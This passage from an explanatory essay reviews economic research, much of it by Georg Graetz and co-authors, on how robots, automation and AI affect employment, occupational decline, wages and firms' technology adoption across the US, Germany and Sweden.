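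Acemoglu and Restrepo's results held after they controlled for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the decline of routine office work, and did not depend on the car industry. The most exposed zones had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. But they acknowledge that other labor-saving technology may have arrived in the same industries along with the robots, in which case the estimates would measure the combined effect.

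In the journal article, Graetz and Michaels reply that the data do not record robot use by region, and that the United States may differ from other countries. The first point is fair, because a zone with many car workers counts as highly exposed even if its own plants bought no robots. This is a reason to treat the American estimates with caution, but it does not explain why they are negative.

Evidence from Germany offers some support for the second point. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner used a similar regional method to study the country from 1994 to 2014. In a 2017 discussion paper, they estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in all, and that new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Their 2021 article also found no net effect on employment. Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States,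 so if robots reduced total employment everywhere, the effect should have been easy to see there.

Graetz and Michaels also tested whether the United States differs from other rich countries. Since the early 1990s, US employment had been slow to recover after recessions. Some economists blamed technology, because firms cut routine jobs in a downturn and the people who lose them take a long time to find other work. If they were right, other rich countries adopting the same technology should have had jobless recoveries too. In *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment did not, even in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries in developed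 countries outside the United States.

This makes it more plausible that American labor markets respond differently, but it doesn't explain why. It is also only indirect evidence on the dispute with Acemoglu and Restrepo, because robots could reduce employment gradually over 15 years without slowing the recovery from any one recession.

In *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs*, de Vries, Gentile and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison, covering 19 industries in 37 countries from 2005 to 2015. They also found that total employment did not fall where robots spread faster. The share of routine manual jobs did fall in high-income countries, but not in emerging economies. They adapted their method, including an instrument based on replaceable tasks, from "Robots at Work", so the criticism about comparing factories with other workplaces may apply to their study too.

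### Why firms, industries and regions give different answers

Studies of individual firms usually find that firms that buy robots hire more people. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Adopters produced about 15 percent more and employed about 4 percent more people than similar firms that did not adopt robots. Labor's share of value added fell by about 5 percentage points, and employment fell at the adopters' competitors. Some groups of workers gained while others lost.

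These findings can all be true at once. Suppose two rival firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 104 employees, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 90. A study of the firm with robots finds a gain of four jobs, and a study that compares it with its rival finds a gap of 14. A study of the industry finds a loss of six. If those six people get jobs in local hotels, a study of the region finds no loss, as in Germany. If they stay out of work, it finds a loss, as in the United States.

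Firms that buy robots also tend to be more productive and faster-growing beforehand, so some of their later success would have happened anyway. Even in Germany, only 1.55 percent of all plants and 8.22 percent of manufacturing plants use robots, according to a survey that Bekhtiar and colleagues cite. Large gains at these plants can therefore add up to only a small gain for the country.

None of these methods directly measures the effect on a whole country's employment. Regional comparisons count new jobs in services, but even they need a model to account for how cheaper goods benefit people in other regions. Schneider cites two meta-analyses of the labor-market research, by Jurkat and colleagues in 2023 and Guarascio and colleagues in 2025. Both found negligible average effects, which agrees with the original finding on total employment. But an average across countries can be close to zero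 even if robots reduce employment in the United States and not in Germany.

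## Which jobs are automated, who loses, and what does Graetz say about AI?

A country can keep the same number of jobs while some occupations disappear and others grow. Much of Graetz's other research is about these changes in occupations.

### Cheap workers and costly machines

Whether a firm automates a task depends on what the worker costs as well as what the machine costs. Feng and Graetz (2015) model this decision in *Rise of the Machines*. The *Economic Journal* published the final version in 2020 as *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation*. In the model, each task has an engineering complexity, which determines how much it costs to build a machine that can do it, and a separate training requirement, which is how long a person needs to learn it.

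How hard a task is for people often differs from how hard it is for machines. Waiting tables takes vision, movement and conversation, which people pick up as small children but engineers find very hard to reproduce. Bookkeeping takes arithmetic, which people need years to learn but machines do easily. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988.

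When two tasks are equally complex, the model predicts that firms will automate the one that needs more training, because trained workers cost more. Suppose a machine that assembles parts and a machine that cooks burgers each cost €30,000 a year. The assembler needed months of training and earns €40,000, while the cook learned the job in days and earns €25,000. Replacing the assembler saves €10,000 a year and replacing the cook loses €5,000, so the firm automates only the assembler's job. If the machines' cost later falls to €20,000 and wages stay the same, replacing the cook saves €5,000 a year, so low pay no longer protects the cook's job.

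To explain job polarization, the model must also assume that some people learn faster than others. The fastest learners become lawyers and researchers, whose work takes long training and is so complex that machines for it are expensive. The slowest learners take jobs that need almost no training, where labor is cheap. Clerks and production workers are in between. Their wages are high enough to make replacing them worthwhile, and their work is simple enough for a machine. Those who lose their jobs move up or down, and wages grow more slowly in the middle than at either end.

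The more common explanation of polarization comes from a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers take over routine tasks, those a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Feng and Graetz point out that cooking fast food is among the most routine kinds of work, yet restaurants still employed people to do it when they wrote, even though a machine for it already existed. Factories had automated assembly work that was arguably harder. They also note that engineers had begun to automate driving and some legal research, which economists had classed as non-routine. Their model sets no permanent limit on what machines can do, which makes it easier to apply to new technology.

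To test the model, they measured how long workers in each US occupation needed to become proficient, in 1971 and in 2008. Occupations with intermediate training requirements lost employment share. Training requirements also fell within those occupations, but not on average in the ones that had needed the least or the most training. In warehouses, for example, storing goods so that someone could find them again used to take some training. In an online retailer's warehouse, software now decides where everything goes, and workers with hand-held devices carry, shelve and pack.

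Employment and wages also grew more slowly in occupations where training requirements fell more. In the final version, training requirements and a measure of complexity account for much of US polarization between 1980 and 2008. These correlations fit the model, but they don't show that wage costs drove firms' decisions. The training figures for the two years also come from different occupational databases, so some of the measured change may reflect differences in how the databases define training.

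### What people lose when their occupation shrinks

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) examines what workers lose as a result by following Swedish workers through official records from 1986 to 2013. Graetz and Michaels are among the five authors, and the *Economic Journal* published the article in 2023.

The researchers identified declining occupations from American data. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of a US Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook that reports employment in hundreds of occupations, and counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than 25 percent. They matched the American occupations to Swedish ones, covering 91 percent of Swedish workers. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 were in occupations that later declined, including typists, telephone operators, machine fitters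 and seamstresses.

Using American figures for Swedish workers has two advantages. The handbook is detailed enough to separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. And if the researchers had used Swedish employment to explain Swedish earnings, anything that affected both would have distorted the comparison. The American declines predict the Swedish ones. Employment in the matched occupations ended up roughly 18 to 33 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in other occupations.

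The main sample consists of about 877,000 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Edin and colleagues compared those in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, county and earnings. Over the next 28 years, people in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total and worked about six months less. When the researchers also limited the comparison to people in similar occupations and industries, the losses shrank to about 2 percent of earnings and two months of work. The total loss equaled between one and a little over two years of a worker's starting pay.

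The smaller figure, which comes from comparing workers in similar occupations, is not necessarily more accurate. That comparison removes more of the other differences between workers, but similar occupations tend to decline together, so it covers a smaller difference in decline. The two results are closer when scaled by how much employment fell. For each 10 percent fall in an occupation's relative employment, its workers lost about 0.8 to 1.3 percent of their earnings.

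Edin and colleagues consider 2 to 5 percent an upper bound on the average loss. If new technology costs typists 3 percent of their earnings and raises everyone else's by 2 percent, comparing typists with other workers shows a gap of 5 percent. The argument assumes that workers in other occupations did not lose on average. They might have lost if former typists moved into similar jobs and pushed down pay there. When the researchers left out groups that contained both declining and non-declining occupations, the estimated losses rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

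The losses were modest partly because people change occupations anyway. By 2013, only 29 percent of the sample still worked in their 1985 occupation. Workers in declining occupations were 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar workers in other occupations. An occupation can therefore shrink a lot through retirement and reduced hiring, without mass dismissals. Those who left did no better than those who stayed, but their leaving probably helped keep the stayers' pay from falling further.

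### The lowest earners in each occupation

Losses were much larger than average for people who were in the bottom third of their own occupation's pay scale in 1985. They lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work.

A simple model of occupational choice predicts the opposite. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with typists who can become cashiers. If changing jobs costs nothing, the best typists should lose most, because few of them will be equally outstanding as cashiers, while the worst typists give up less by moving. The model fits the Swedish results only if changing jobs is costly, and costlier for people who are less productive in the new job, perhaps because they take longer to find one.

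The unemployment records partly support this explanation. Bottom-third workers in declining occupations spent 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in other occupations, and more time in government retraining. But unemployment and retraining account for only 22 percent of the work they lost. The rest may be job search without benefits, private training or time outside the labor force, none of which appear in the data.

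Technology was not behind every decline, but the losses were about the same when the researchers kept only the occupations where the handbook linked the decline to technology. They also used two measures of whether a specific machine or program could replace an occupation, regardless of what had happened to its employment. One, based on their own knowledge of the technologies, gave earnings losses of 5 to 7 percent. The other, based on a standard web search, gave 1 to 3 percent but was imprecise.

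An earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, even though one might expect strong unions and heavy spending on helping people find new work to make losses smaller in Sweden. The US data were much noisier, however.

### Pay and the speed of adoption

In the raw data, pay rises only slightly faster in growing occupations than in others, although the gap should be larger if technology is changing which workers firms want. One reason may be that growing occupations attract newcomers who are less productive than existing staff, which pulls down average pay. Graetz and his co-authors tried to remove this effect for Sweden between 1996 and 2013 in *Understanding Occupational Wage Growth* (Adermon, Ek and colleagues, 2026).

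They looked only at people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, so the mix of workers could not change. These people also get raises because they gain experience. To account for this, they assumed that workers stop gaining useful skills after about 30 years, and treated any pay growth at that point as a change in what the occupation itself pays. Measured this way, pay did rise more in occupations where employment grew. That suggests employers wanted more of these workers, because pay should have fallen if the growth had come from more people wanting to enter the occupations.

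The extra demand may come from technology, but changes in what consumers buy would have the same effect, and Adermon and colleagues do not measure technology directly. Their estimates of how much these changes added to wage inequality also depend heavily on the 30-year assumption, more than doubling with 25 years and falling by over two thirds with 35.

How quickly new technology affects workers depends on how quickly firms buy it. For *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (2025), Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, including Graetz, surveyed about 3,000 German firms in 2021 and 2022. They asked about frontier technologies, meaning equipment developed since the late 2000s that largely controls itself and is part of the firm's central IT system. Cloud computing and smart robots qualify, but conventional industrial robots belong to an older category. AI was part of 26 percent of frontier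 investments in office technology and 11 percent of those in production technology.

The share of firms making their main investment in frontier office technology each year fell from just over 6 percent before the pandemic to 3.6 percent during it. For production technology, the share fell from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. Arntz and colleagues estimate that firms lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of normal investment over a pandemic period that averaged about two years. Many firms bought tools for remote work, but these purchases did not make up for the fall. From 2016 to 2022, the frontier share of office equipment rose by only 3 percentage points. Interviews ended in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so the survey provides little evidence on how fast firms adopt later AI.

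### Graetz on AI

Graetz's most detailed discussion of the future of work starts with wages rather than the number of jobs. Average wage growth equals productivity growth plus the rate of change in labor's share of income. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and labor's share shrinks by half a percent a year, wages grow by about 1.5 percent. Graetz (2020) asked in *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future* whether technology had been shrinking that share.

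Graetz used Acemoglu and Restrepo's method. In their framework, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while innovation also creates new tasks, such as web design, that people initially do. If the two keep pace, workers share fully in productivity growth. Graetz took the change in labor's share in the United States and five European countries from 1987 to 2007, subtracted the effects of shifts between industries and of firms' responses to changing wages and capital costs, and attributed the rest to the balance between automation and new tasks.

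The balance was negative in all six countries. Over the twenty years, it held wages about 10 percent below what productivity growth alone would have delivered in most of them, and less than 5 percent below in France. Because the balance is what remains after the other explanations, it could also include the effects of offshoring or of firms' growing market power. But it tended to worsen in the same industries in the United States and Europe, as one would expect if a shared technology were responsible.

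This means that for two decades before modern AI, automation had been taking over workers' tasks faster than new ones appeared. Jobs did not necessarily disappear, since workers can get a smaller share of income while employment holds steady, as it roughly did in "Robots at Work".

Graetz is skeptical of everyone's forecasts about AI. He cites research by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that experts most often predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong soon. In 2017, 38 percent of a panel of economists agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in rich countries, 33 percent disagreed and 29 percent were uncertain.

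Graetz proposes letting people bet on outcomes. For example, a contract could pay one euro if real wages in the European Union grow more slowly than productivity over five years. If it trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60 percent, and anyone who knows better can profit by trading, which corrects the price. Graetz acknowledges that gambling laws may be an obstacle, and that few people may want to trade a contract that takes years to pay out.

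He was more reassuring in a 2022 interview, Uppsala University's *The technology shift*, where he called it a mistake to think the number of jobs is fixed. People who work earn money and spend it, which creates work for others, and economies have adapted to changes as large as the move from farming to industry. Adapting can be hard in the short term, he said, but "in the long term this has never been a problem". His main concern was that technology might change too quickly for people to keep up.

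The number of jobs isn't fixed, so not every automated job is a job lost. But this doesn't guarantee good wages, because extra spending raises the demand for labor only where people can still do the work more cheaply than machines. The historical record is also reassuring about AI only if AI spreads at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. Edin and colleagues make the same caveat about their own results. They note that the declines they studied were gradual, and that rapid progress in machine learning could make the next ones faster and leave fewer good jobs to move to.

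They also warn that past declines largely spared the most skilled occupations. Graetz's model with Feng explains why this could change. In 2020 he wrote that firms would like to replace their most expensive workers but did not yet have the technology to do so. If AI makes complex professional work cheap to automate, the long training that used to protect lawyers and researchers would give firms a reason to replace them first. Many of them would also lose more than a typist did, because they have invested more in skills that are useful only in their own profession.

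None of these works estimates AI's effect on employment, and early studies by other economists have reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations were unaffected. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Both results may be right if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. Swedish occupations shrank partly in this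 way, and a study that follows people who already have jobs will mostly miss the harm to those who never got one. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and the American records end in 2025, so neither study covers the much more capable systems that firms have begun to use since.
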